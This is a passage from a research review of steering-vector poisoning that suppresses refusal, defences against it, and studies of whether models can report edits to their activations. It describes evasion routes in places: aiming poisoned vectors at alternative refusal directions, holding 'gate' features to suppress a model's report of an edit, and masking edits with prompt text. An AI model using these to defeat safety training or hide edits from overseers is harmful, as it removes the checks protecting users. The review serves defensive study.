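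The advertised behaviour changed by at most 9 points, and applying the formula to clean vectors made little difference. A user could therefore apply it to every downloaded vector without first deciding which look suspicious, but would need the model's weights to estimate r̂.

The 82% may be optimistic because the defence removed exactly the direction the attack targeted. In practice, the supplier and the user would each estimate the refusal direction from their own prompts. If the two estimates have cosine similarity c, removing the user's direction cancels only a fraction c² of a push along the supplier's direction, which is 81% when c is 0.9 and 25% when c is 0.5.

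A simpler defence is to reject any vector whose cosine with −r̂ exceeds some limit. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this against a supplier who knows the limit, using Llama's lowercase vector. Without a limit, the best attack had a success rate of 55%. A limit of 0.30 reduced this to 8.3%, and a limit of 0.10 reduced it to 5.7%, compared with 4.3% for the clean vector.

A cosine limit that is safe for one vector may be too loose for another. At least one of the eight datasets produced poisoned vectors with an average cosine of only 0.22, and every dataset reached an attack success rate of at least 20%, so a limit of 0.30 would have let some effective attacks through. Lowering the limit to 0.10 would have been much safer and would still have allowed every clean vector in the study.

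A user who can run this check can detect the chosen edit more easily than a random one. A random vector in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, while the poisoned lowercase vector had a cosine of 0.48.

The check may not work on every model. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* measured how closely a vector's cosine with the refusal direction is related to its effect on attack success when the vector is combined with a jailbreak template. The cosine explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B. The study also found that removing the refusal component consistently reduced the vectors' effect on attack success, which supports the defence for unpoisoned vectors.

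### If refusal uses several directions

Subtracting one direction from a steering vector removes only the push along that direction. Suppose activations have a third entry and the model also uses (0, 0, 1) to control refusal. A supplier who knows this could produce the vector (2.5, −5, −2). Removing r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) leaves (4, −3, −2), which still pushes 2 units away from refusal along (0, 0, 1).

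Models seem to have more than one direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to control refusal using gradients, instead of computing them by subtracting averages. They still used the difference-in-means direction to generate the refusals and harmful answers used as training targets. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grew.

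They also looked for directions that work independently of one another. Orthogonal directions might still interact, because later layers mix them. In Gemma-2-2B, erasing one refusal direction also weakened an orthogonal one in later layers. This is a problem for the defence, because a vector with no component along r̂ at the layer where the user adds it could still reduce that component in later layers.

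Wollschläger and colleagues therefore required that erasing either direction leave the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this condition and still broke refusal more often than random ones, although each new one was generally less effective. In Gemma-2-2B, one of the two models that Aidakhmetov and colleagues attacked, erasing four of these directions together broke refusal more often than erasing the usual difference-in-means direction.

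A supplier could aim the word changes at one of these other directions, and the cleaned vector would keep most of the effect. Aidakhmetov and colleagues didn't test this. Their supplier who knew the cosine limit was still trying to align the vector with the usual direction, so the good result against that supplier doesn't rule out an attack along another direction. Such an attack might be weaker than Wollschläger and colleagues' results suggest, because they erased their independent directions throughout the model, which is a stronger intervention than adding a vector at one layer.

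*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that the directions for 11 kinds of refusal typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, so removing one would take out only 16% to 36% of a push along another. But erasing the direction for safety refusals largely eliminated refusals on safety grounds, while the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in other categories, such as incomplete requests or tasks beyond their abilities. This is somewhat reassuring, because a poisoner mainly wants to suppress safety refusals, and the usual direction seems to account for most of those.

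A user who knows several refusal directions can remove them all from a steering vector. If the directions are at right angles to one another, the user subtracts the vector's component along each, which gives (4, −3, 0) in the example. Removing five directions out of several thousand should change an unrelated steering vector very little. But Wollschläger and colleagues say there may be refusal directions they haven't found, so even a cleaned vector needs testing on harmful prompts.

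### Robust averaging

Another defence is to change how the user computes the vector, so that a few bad examples can't move it far. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They built vectors for six behaviours, including power-seeking and willingness to cooperate with other AI systems, using 800 pairs of examples for each. They then corrupted up to 40% of the pairs in three ways.

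Simple arithmetic predicts much of what they found. Let v be the clean vector and p the share of corrupted pairs.

| Corruption | Expected vector | Effect on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings replace the examples | (1 − p)v | None |
| Labels swapped within pairs | (1 − 2p)v | None if p is below 50% |
| Pairs for another behaviour, with vector u | (1 − p)v + pu | Turns towards u |

Random strings add no consistent direction to the difference between averages, so they only shorten the vector. Even at 40% corruption, they usually had little effect on steering. Swapped labels shorten the vector faster, to 60% of its length when 20% of the labels are swapped, and steering clearly deteriorated above that level. A user could correct most of either kind of damage by increasing the steering strength.

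Targeted corruption did the most harm because it changes the vector's direction. If u is as long as v and at right angles to it, replacing 30% of the pairs produces a vector whose cosine with u is about 0.39. The steered model often showed less of the intended behaviour and more of the injected one, although in some tests on the two larger models the injected behaviour didn't increase. Anderson and colleagues found that steering tolerated corruption of any type fairly well when it affected 10% to 20% of the data.

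To limit the damage from poisoned examples, a defender can replace the ordinary average of the activations with a robust one, which gives less weight to examples far from the rest. Suppose five activations have the values 4, 5, 5, 6 and 30 in some direction. Their average is 10. Giving the 30 a tenth of the normal weight lowers the average to about 5.6, close to the other four values.

Lee and Valiant's method finds the central region of the data and gives points outside it less weight the farther away they are. When up to 30% of the examples were random strings, the resulting vector steered as well as one built from only the clean examples. The method also recovered most of the steering performance lost to swapped labels, and to injected behaviours whose vectors pointed roughly opposite to the intended one. It had almost no effect on uncorrupted datasets.

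The method was less reliable when the two behaviours were similar. When Anderson and colleagues added power-seeking examples to a wealth-seeking dataset, it gave less weight to some of the genuine examples, and the vector turned further towards power-seeking than it did with an ordinary average. Other robust methods did worse overall. Some found no outliers, probably because activations don't follow the bell-shaped distribution those methods assume. Using ten times as many examples didn't solve the problem.

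Robust averaging relies on most of the examples being clean, so it would probably do little against the poisoned texts of Aidakhmetov and colleagues. Their attack spread about 120 changes over 40 texts, with no more than five in any one text, so it must have altered at least 24 of them, which is more than half. Each altered text is also meant to stay close to its original, so there may be no outliers to find. Neither group tested robust averaging against this attack.

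Users may be better off writing their own example texts. Aidakhmetov and colleagues needed only 20 pairs for each vector, and a user who wants lowercase replies could write that many in an afternoon.

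## Asking a model whether its activations were edited

A customer of a hosted model can't examine its activations or any vector the host adds to them, but can ask the model whether anyone has edited them. With this method, steering is easier, not harder, to detect than random noise. In two studies that tried both, models reported steering vectors much more readily than random vectors of the same length.

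A model's answer about whether its activations were edited is informative only if it depends on the edit. A model that always answers yes flags every attack, but its answers can't distinguish edited runs from unedited ones. Researchers therefore ask the same question in unedited runs, and more careful researchers also check whether the edit makes the model answer yes to unrelated questions.

### Lindsey's experiment on Claude

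In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested nine Claude models made by Anthropic, Lindsey's employer. Lindsey told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

Each injected thought was a steering vector for one word. For "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then added this vector at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply.

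A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before using the word for that concept. The last condition matters because a model can also infer the injection by reading its own text. When a vector for "amphitheaters" was injected at a late layer, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and only then changed its answer.

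Opus 4.1 and its predecessor, Opus 4, did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the best strengths, 2 and 4. The models mostly failed to report weaker edits, while much stronger ones produced garbled text or replies only about the concept. In 100 unedited trials, Opus 4.1 never reported a thought.

Zero false positives in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. If a service had 100 edited runs among a million a day, a test that caught 20% of them would find 20, but a false-positive rate of 0.1% would add about 1,000 false alarms.

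Detection also required a prompt that told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes in 42% of edited runs and 20% of unedited ones, and only 2 of 50 replies in edited runs contained a hint of the injected concept. A user who doesn't suspect an edit is unlikely to discover one by asking such a general question.

Lindsey ran two checks on the main result. The first tested whether the vectors made the model say yes to anything, and they didn't increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. The second tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought just to bring up the concept. When told it could discuss any concept if it found no injected thought, the model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

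### Random and reversed vectors

Opus 4.1 reported no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, where it reported 9 out of 100. At strength 2, it correctly reported concept vectors about 20% of the time, so at that length they are easier for it to report than random vectors. The true gap is probably larger. A random vector has no concept to name, so the 9% presumably counts any report of a thought, while the 20% counts only reports that named the right concept.

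Lindsey also subtracted concept vectors instead of adding them. At strength 4, the model reported these reversed vectors about as often as ordinary ones. The reverse of the "bread" vector, for example, has no obvious meaning, and the words the model gave for reversed vectors followed no pattern. The model can evidently report an edit that has no recognisable meaning.

A vector and its reverse lie along the same line, and the model's later layers may respond strongly to changes along it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found something similar in smaller models, where edits along meaningful directions usually moved late activations further than equally large random edits did. If that also happens in Claude, it may fail to report random vectors because most of their effect fades before it answers.

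### Replication on two large open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, among the largest models with published weights. They tested 821 concepts at many layers and strengths.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Edited trials | 61,575 | 26,272 |
| Reported a thought, worst layer | 3.6% (layer 80) | 4.3% (layer 70) |
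| Reported a thought, best layer | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Named the right concept, best layer | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| Reported a thought without an edit | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The detection rates leave out incoherent replies, which were common at high strengths and late layers. A user would probably notice something was wrong with those replies anyway. The false-positive figures are weak evidence because there were few unedited trials. Zero false positives in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

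Both models often reported a thought but named the wrong one. Qwen's usual guess, "apple", seems to be a default, since the unedited model gives it a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Unedited Llama doesn't have this default, yet "apple" was also its most frequent wrong guess. In both models, the wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, regardless of the injected concept.

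Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance without identifying it, and that they name the right concept only because the vector pushes them to write about it. When the researchers stopped the edit at the end of the prompt, Qwen still reported thoughts at about the same rate but named the right concept much less often, especially when the edit was at a later layer. Wrong guesses also appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took up to about 43 words on average.

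Even if the model names the wrong word, such as "apple", its answer can still warn a user that something is wrong. But the user can't rely on the model's description to find out what the edit was for.

### A tendency to say yes

Lederman and Mahowald, like Lindsey, found that edits rarely changed the answers to simple factual questions. But such questions may be too easy to reveal a tendency to say yes, so they also wrote false claims in the same format as the injection prompt. With the strongest edit at layer 30, Qwen said it could feel hands in 29% of coherent replies and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%.

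Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it accepted either claim, so a tendency to accept strange claims in this format probably explains only some of its reports. At many other layers, that tendency could explain nearly all of them. When the researchers showed the edited model a transcript and asked whether a different model had received an injected thought, it answered yes about as often as when they asked about itself.

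In an earlier version of the study, Lederman and Mahowald took the difference between the two rates at some layers as evidence that models have direct access to their own states. They have since lost confidence in that interpretation. The question about another model used a much longer prompt, and equally long prompts about the model itself also got few reports. With a shorter prompt about another model, the difference shrank but often didn't disappear.

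This matters more for deciding whether models can introspect than for detecting attacks. If a model never agrees with the claim about the cow in normal runs but agrees in 16% of edited ones, a defender can use the question to detect some edits, whatever the reason for the answer. The defender could ask several such questions, but would have to measure how often the unedited model answers yes to each.

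### Asking after the edit has ended

In Lindsey's experiment, the edit was still active while the model answered, so it could have influenced the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) edited the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, while it processed the scripted opening of a conversation. They then switched off the edit before asking the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The only remaining trace of the edit was in the model's cache, which stores results from earlier tokens for later ones to use.

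Asked plainly, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an edit and 0.2% without one. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might obtain information about its earlier activations, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an edit and 0.8% without one. Gaussian noise of the same length as the concept vector had almost no effect on this probability, which agrees with Lindsey's result for random vectors.

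The document may have helped for some reason other than its explanation. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient, meaningless filler text of the same length worked best. Accuracy, averaged over edited and unedited runs, was 84% with the filler and 68% with no added text. On Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. A defender would therefore need to find and test a suitable prompt for each model.

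Results on the control questions were also mixed. The edits changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under some prompts, the answers to these harder questions changed more than the answer about injection. The edits may partly work by disturbing any answer the model is unsure of.

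Signs of an edit can be much stronger inside the model than in its final answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts activations at intermediate layers into token probabilities. The edit brought the probability of "yes" close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, but that probability fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern in trials where their models denied any injection. The ratio of "yes" to "no" in middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in unedited runs. A host could monitor this signal, but a customer who sees only the reply couldn't.

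### How an edit overrides the default "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, traced how an edit changes Gemma3-27B's answer. They injected vectors for 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, then broke the computation in the later MLPs into separate features, much as a sparse autoencoder breaks up activations.

Some of these features, which the researchers call gates, push the answer towards "no". The gates are most active when there is no edit, and many become less active as an edit gets stronger, whether the vector is added or subtracted. This could help explain why Opus 4.1 reported reversed vectors too.

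Other features, called evidence carriers, respond to the edit and suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of them, mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each responds more strongly the further an edit pushes the activations in that carrier's preferred direction. For example, one that normally responds to geological terms also responds to a vector for "granite". Any small group of carriers has little effect, but together they can suppress the gates enough for the model to answer "yes".

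Macar and colleagues tested this account by changing the gates directly. At strength 4, the model reported 39.5% of edits. Restoring up to 200 gates to their values from unedited runs, with the edit still in place, reduced this to 10.1%. Copying gate values from edited runs into unedited ones made the model report a thought in up to 25.1% of runs. Blocking all the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

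The researchers also blocked the features that most strongly promote "yes", but doing so made no meaningful difference. This is evidence against the idea that concept vectors simply push the model towards "yes".

The gate experiment also suggests how an attacker could keep a model from reporting an edit. Someone who can edit activations could also hold the gates at their normal values, as the researchers did. This would remove most of the reports and leave the edit in place.

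Gemma's detection rate ranged from 0% for "monuments" to 97% for "trees", and was below 32% for 258 of the 500 concepts. An attacker with several effective vectors could use the one with the lowest detection rate. Chosen edits therefore have a higher detection rate than random ones only on average.

### Preference training and refusal

Models apparently learn to distinguish edited from unedited runs late in training. The base version of Gemma3-27B, trained only to predict text, reported a thought in about 40% of runs whether or not its activations had been edited.

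To find which training stage makes the difference, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage. After the model was trained to imitate example replies, it reported thoughts more often in unedited runs than in edited ones. The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO, false positives fell to about zero, and the detection rate was 9.8 percentage points higher than the false-positive rate.

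The comparison between preferred and rejected replies seems to be what teaches a model to detect edits to its activations. In Macar and colleagues' own training runs, DPO on 5,000 pairs raised the detection rate to 14.4 points above the false-positive rate. Training on only the preferred replies left it 13.5 points below, and swapping the preferred and rejected replies left it 21.8 points below. The subject of the replies mattered much less, since every type of data worked to some extent. The researchers don't know why preference training has this effect.

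The same training can make a model deny edits it would otherwise report. At strength 2, the ordinary Gemma model reported only 10.8% of edits. When the researchers erased its refusal direction, using the method of Arditi and colleagues, the rate rose to 63.8%. They argue that chat models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that removing refusal weakens this denial. False positives also rose, from 0% to 7.3%, which would be far too many for an alarm used on every run.

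Erasing the refusal direction is also a standard attack on safety training, and an attacker who does this might unintentionally make the model more likely to report any further edit. The refusal direction had already been erased in the runs used to calculate the 7.3% rate, so someone looking for that attack would count the model's reports of an edit in those runs as correct. By that measure, the model reported the attack in only 7.3% of runs, but the question asked about an injected word, and a different question might have worked better.

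Adding a trained vector can increase reports, as removing refusal does. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that, when added permanently to Gemma, raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points with no false positives. They trained it to make the model answer correctly in both edited and unedited runs, whereas erasing the refusal direction involves no such training.

### A shift in every answer

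Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting the Disturbance* that apparent detection in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, comes entirely from a general shift towards "yes". They added a concept vector to the tokens of one sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. They measured the answer in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

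Without an edit, the logit for "yes" was 3.96 lower than the logit for "no". A strong edit at the first layer raised it by 3.19 relative to "no". Hahami and colleagues counted any rise above the unedited level as a detection, which gave an accuracy of 97.3%. But the same edit raised "yes" by 3.22 on factual questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

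Even with the strong edit, "yes" was about 0.77 below "no" on average, so a user would usually have seen "no" in the replies. Someone who could read the probabilities might still have detected this edit with either question, which would be useful to a host. However, accuracy was close to 50% for edits from layer 12 onwards.

A general shift towards "yes" can't help a model answer a question whose answer is a number. Hahami and colleagues showed the model ten sentences, edited its activations on one of them and asked which it was. For edits at layer 2, the model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger edit, with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared for edits at later layers.

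The model may have identified the edited sentence in a fairly simple way. After an edit at layer 2, every attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer) in the next layer gave more weight to the edited sentence, and later layers could then turn that into a sentence number. This shows that information about the edit can affect an answer, but the test doesn't show that the model can tell whether an edit was made. The prompt said that one sentence contained an injected thought, so the model would have named a sentence even if none did.

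### Self-reports at chance

Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (August 2026) found no useful self-report of activation edits in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. The largest test used Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on questions from 12 standard benchmarks. Ferrara edited activations at layer 16, asked the model whether its computation had changed, and compared each edited run with an unedited run on the same question. Over 11,216 pairs, the self-reports distinguished edited from unedited runs with an AUROC of 0.5007, which is practically chance.

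The models' answers hardly depended on the edit. In a smaller test of all eight models, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer, that nothing had changed, in every run Ferrara could score, whether edited or not. Mistral-7B reported a change in 94.9% of edited runs and 89.5% of unedited ones. A model that always gives the same answer has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, however much information about the edit its activations contain.

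Qwen's stated confidence averaged 0.62 in edited runs and 0.86 in unedited ones, which gave an AUROC of 0.647 for telling the two apart. This was the best of eight results, and Ferrara didn't correct for choosing it afterwards, so the true figure may be lower.

The activations contained much more information about the edits than the models' answers did. Ferrara trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of an activation's entries, to separate edited runs from unedited ones. On 48 activations not used in training, the probe was right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75% for Mistral. At deeper layers it made no mistakes for either model, so the edit was still detectable when the model answered.

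The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on 144 labelled activations, while the models were given no examples. Fine-tuning Qwen to report a similar kind of edit made its answers almost perfect too. A host with access to activations would still do better to train a probe than to ask a model that hasn't been fine-tuned for this task, at least for edits the host can anticipate.

### The effect-matched control

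Ferrara also compared the targeted edits with random ones. A model might report targeted edits more often simply because they do more damage, so Ferrara tried to match the two kinds by their effect on next-token probabilities. Ferrara measured this effect with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL divergence.

Ferrara tried to match the effect of random edits to that of targeted ones in two models, but succeeded only with Qwen2.5-7B, where the divergence was 0.231 for random edits and 0.234 for targeted ones. For Mistral-7B, it was 0.080 and 0.057, so the random edits were about 40% more disruptive. For the other six models, Ferrara used random directions of length 1 without matching their effect.

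Seven of the eight models reported a change more often after a random edit than after a targeted one. For Phi-4, the rates were 58.0% and 29.5%, but Phi-4 is one of the models without effect matching, so its random edits may have been more disruptive. In Qwen, where the matching worked, the rates were about 4% and 0%, a difference of about four runs, which is too few to support a general conclusion.

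The targeted edits also differ from concept injection. They included scaling an activation, setting it to zero, weakening an attention head and suppressing a sparse autoencoder feature. Most of them remove or resize something the model has already computed, whereas concept injection adds something unrelated to the text. The edits contain no concept for the model to name, and Ferrara didn't choose them to produce a particular behaviour.

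So these experiments don't compare chosen edits with random ones in the way that matters for a steering attack. The closest attack is probably erasing the refusal direction, which also removes part of an activation. Self-report would be a poor defence against that attack if models are generally worse at reporting removals than additions, but neither Ferrara nor Macar and colleagues compared removals with additions directly.

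### Which findings conflict

Ferrara describes the results as showing that current open models can't introspect on this kind of edit. The positive results come mostly from larger models and from concept vectors. The prompts also differed. Ferrara required replies in a fixed data format, and Macar and colleagues found that a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B, though not in Qwen3-235B. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. The results for Gemma, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B would, however, contradict a broader claim that no open model can report an edit.

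Studies by Ferrara and by Hahami and colleagues both found that yes-or-no answers from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave no useful evidence of an edit. This is consistent with the model's success at locating an edited sentence, because choosing among sentences is a different task from deciding whether an edit took place.

Studies disagree about how much of the apparent detection comes from a tendency to say yes. Hahami and colleagues found that this tendency explained all of it in their model, whereas Lindsey found no sign of the tendency in Claude. Model size is an obvious explanation for the difference, but it may not be the only one. Macar and colleagues found that removing refusal also improved detection in four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The questions about hands and cows suggest that the tendency accounts for part of the apparent detection even in a large model.

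Researchers also disagree about whether models can identify the injected concept. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked their model to pick from a list of nine concepts, it correctly chose "programming" 99.9% of the time but never chose "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that a vector can make its own concept a more likely answer without the model recognising that anyone injected it. The list test can't distinguish between these explanations, but neither affects whether the model can report that an injection happened.

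The results for random edits seem to conflict because the studies made different comparisons. Lindsey and Pearson-Vogel et al. both compared concept vectors with random vectors of the same length, and the models responded more to the concept vectors. Ferrara compared random directions with edits that weren't steering vectors. All three results could arise if models respond mainly to how much an edit disturbs them, because a concept vector may disturb a model more than a random vector of the same length.

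To test that explanation, researchers would need to compare steering vectors with random vectors that disturb the output equally. If the models reported both equally often, the amount of disturbance would explain the difference in how often they report vectors of equal length. An attacker could reduce the disturbance by using a shorter vector, as long as it still stopped the model from refusing.

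## A model trained to report edits

Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open chat models to report edits to their activations. Before training, the models reported at most 8.1% of edits. Afterward, the best model reported 95.5% of steering vectors for concepts it hadn't seen in training, and another reported almost none of the random vectors of the same length. The training had taught the models not to report random vectors, so this result doesn't show that random edits are harder to detect. The training also made the models easier to steer and at least one of them less safe.

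### What the models learned to answer

Each steering vector stood for one concept, such as "love". Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed it much as Lindsey did, with 152 neutral words for comparison. They added the vector at the last token of the prompt, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. In the prompt, they asked the model whether it detected any injected thoughts, and the correct answer named the concept.

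The researchers trained the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. The data covered 500 concepts in 6,828 examples, plus an equal number of ordinary instructions meant to preserve general ability. Training took about four hours per model on one graphics processor, so most hosts could afford it.

| Share of detection examples | Edit | Correct answer |
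|---|---|---|
| 50% | Concept vector | Name the concept |
| 25% | Concept vector, with a prompt suggesting a different concept | Name the injected concept and reject the suggestion |
| 12.5% | Random Gaussian vector of the same length | No injection |
| 12.5% | None | No injection |

The appendix counts the random vectors as negatives, on the grounds that they have no semantic content. So in one example out of eight, the models learned to report no edit when the activations had been edited. They were learning to recognise concept vectors, a narrower task than recognising edits.

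### Detection on new concepts

The main test used 121 concepts that were absent from training. They included everyday objects, abstractions, verbs, technical formats such as computer code, and words in 13 languages.

| Model | Reported before training | Reported after training | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
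| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models reported an edit in an unedited run. Size doesn't explain the differences between them, since Qwen 2.5 7B did almost twice as well as the slightly larger Llama 3 8B.

The result for DeepSeek 7B is surprising because the model did much better in an earlier version of the study, which trained only that model, on 40 concepts. At the best strength, the model reported 19 of 20 new concepts and named 17 of them. The revised study changed the training data, the range of strengths and the test concepts. The change in test concepts probably did not cause the drop, since Gemma's detection rate stayed between 87% and 95% for every kind of concept.

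The zero false-positive rate didn't hold in every test. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa varied which token of Gemma's prompt they edited, they measured false-positive rates of 6% for the first token, 4% for a middle one and 5% for the last. They also edited the last token in the main test, at the same layer of the same model, so it is unclear why one test gave 5% and the other 0%. Even a 4% rate would be far too high for an alarm that checks every run.

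Detection worked less well at early layers. When the researchers trained and tested Gemma a quarter of the way through its layers, it reported an edit in every unedited run. They give its detection rate there as 44%, which can't be right if it always reported an edit. In a separate test in the appendix, the rate at that depth was 12%, compared with 87% to 91% from the halfway point onwards. They think the model hasn't yet formed a representation of meaning that early. An attacker might exploit this, since early edits can work well, as the wedding vector did in GPT-2-XL.

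Llama 3 8B also did much better in the layer test, with 88% detection at about the same depth where the main test found 43.3%. The main test's figure varied by less than a percentage point across five training seeds, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the gap. Detection rates evidently depend a good deal on details of the set-up.

Reporting also depended on the strength of the edit. Gemma reported almost no edits below strength 1 and more than 90% at strength 2, so an attacker whose vector works below the threshold would mostly escape notice. The signal formula predicts a sharp rise like this.

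### Why the model ignored noise

Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected 50 random vectors, each as long as a concept vector, into the trained Gemma model. It reported an injection for only three of them (6%). In a separate test of different kinds of vectors, it reported none of the random directions.

Both figures measure how well the model learned the answers it was trained to give, so they don't show that random vectors leave a weaker trace in the activations. If the researchers had labelled random vectors as edits, the model might have learned to report them just as reliably. In the constructed example, the total-distance test, which wasn't trained to ignore noise, detected random edits about as often as chosen edits along an ordinary direction.

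Training two copies of a model, one with each label for the noise, would separate these possibilities. If the copy trained to report noise still missed most of it, noise would be hard for the model to detect. Until then, Lindsey's result on Claude is better evidence that models find random edits harder to report, because that experiment didn't involve training on this task.

Teaching a model to ignore noise is also a questionable choice for a defence, since random edits can break refusal. A model trained with this mix would probably deny having been edited in most of those cases. A defender could instead label random vectors as edits without asking the model to name a concept.

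The other controls tested whether text could mislead Gemma. When the prompt named the wrong concept, the model still named the injected one 89% of the time. When a system prompt established a different topic, the model was right only 70% of the time. In the remaining cases it presumably failed to report any edit, since it didn't name the wrong concept. For instance, when the prompt was full of remarks about cats and a different concept was injected, it answered that it had detected no anomalies. Someone who controls both the edit and part of the prompt could use this to hide some attacks.

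### Which vectors the training missed

Fonseca Rivera and Africa compared the difference in means used in training with eight other ways to compute a vector for the same concept, and with a random direction. They scaled all the vectors to the same length. Some of the alternatives also subtract one typical activation from another. Others use the weights of a classifier that separates texts about the concept from neutral texts. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction in which the concept's activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) apply other statistical criteria.

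| How the vector was computed | Cosine with the usual concept vector | Reported by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (used in training) | 1.000 | 89% |
| Difference from a geometric median | 0.937 | 96% |
| Difference between cluster centres | 0.913 | 96% |
| Logistic regression classifier | 0.856 | 91% |
| Support vector machine classifier | 0.799 | 89% |
| Ridge regression | 0.699 | 64% |
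| PCA | 0.287 | 1% |
| ICA | 0.287 | 3% |
| LDA | 0.241 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.002 | 0% |

The researchers conclude that the model detects particular directions rather than anomalies in general. This fits the table well, but their summary is slightly inaccurate. They write that vectors with a cosine above 0.6 had detection rates of at least 67% and the rest about 0%. Ridge regression, at a cosine of 0.699, reached only 64%, and LDA reached 9%. None of the vectors had a cosine between 0.287 and 0.699, so the data can't show that the cutoff is at 0.6. It could be anywhere in that gap, or detection could rise gradually across it.

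Detection rises steeply with strength, which may explain much of the drop. Suppose the model responds only to the part of an edit that lies along the usual concept vector. At strength 4, a PCA vector with a cosine of 0.287 to that vector would then count as an edit of strength 1.1, close to the level where Gemma reported almost nothing. The model might report the PCA vector if it were three or four times longer. This explanation can't account for all of the drop, because by the same calculation the ridge vector would count as strength 2.8, where the detection rate should be well above 64%.

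A missed vector matters to a defender only if it also changes the model's behaviour. The PCA, ICA and LDA vectors differ so much from the usual ones that they may steer poorly, which detection rates don't measure. But some unfamiliar directions are effective attacks, including the sparse autoencoder features of Korznikov and colleagues and the independent refusal directions of Wollschläger and colleagues. An attacker who knew how a model had been trained could look among such directions for one that differs from the training vectors.

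In the transfer test, the researchers changed how they computed each concept's vector but kept its purpose the same. The test therefore doesn't show whether the trained model would report a vector that suppresses refusal, even one computed by the familiar difference-in-means method. A defender could include refusal vectors in the training data, but would still have to anticipate the attacker's direction.

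### How different edits produce the same report

The vectors for "anger" and "volcano" point in different directions, but the trained model has to give the same kind of answer for both. To find out how it does this, Fonseca Rivera and Africa ran Gemma with and without an edit and subtracted one set of activations from the other at each layer. The difference at a later layer contains what remains of the edit plus what the layers in between added in response.

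The researchers averaged the differences at the final layer over the training concepts and called the result the detection direction. For 18 new concepts, the cosine between the difference and this direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at layer 28, where they made the edit, to about 0.75 at layer 41. They describe this as many different vectors rotating towards one shared direction.

A small example shows how such a rotation can happen. The edits (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at right angles. If later layers respond to each by adding (0, 0, 2), the differences become (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), and the cosine between them is 0.8. The model can now detect both edits by checking only the third entry, and the first two entries still identify the concept.

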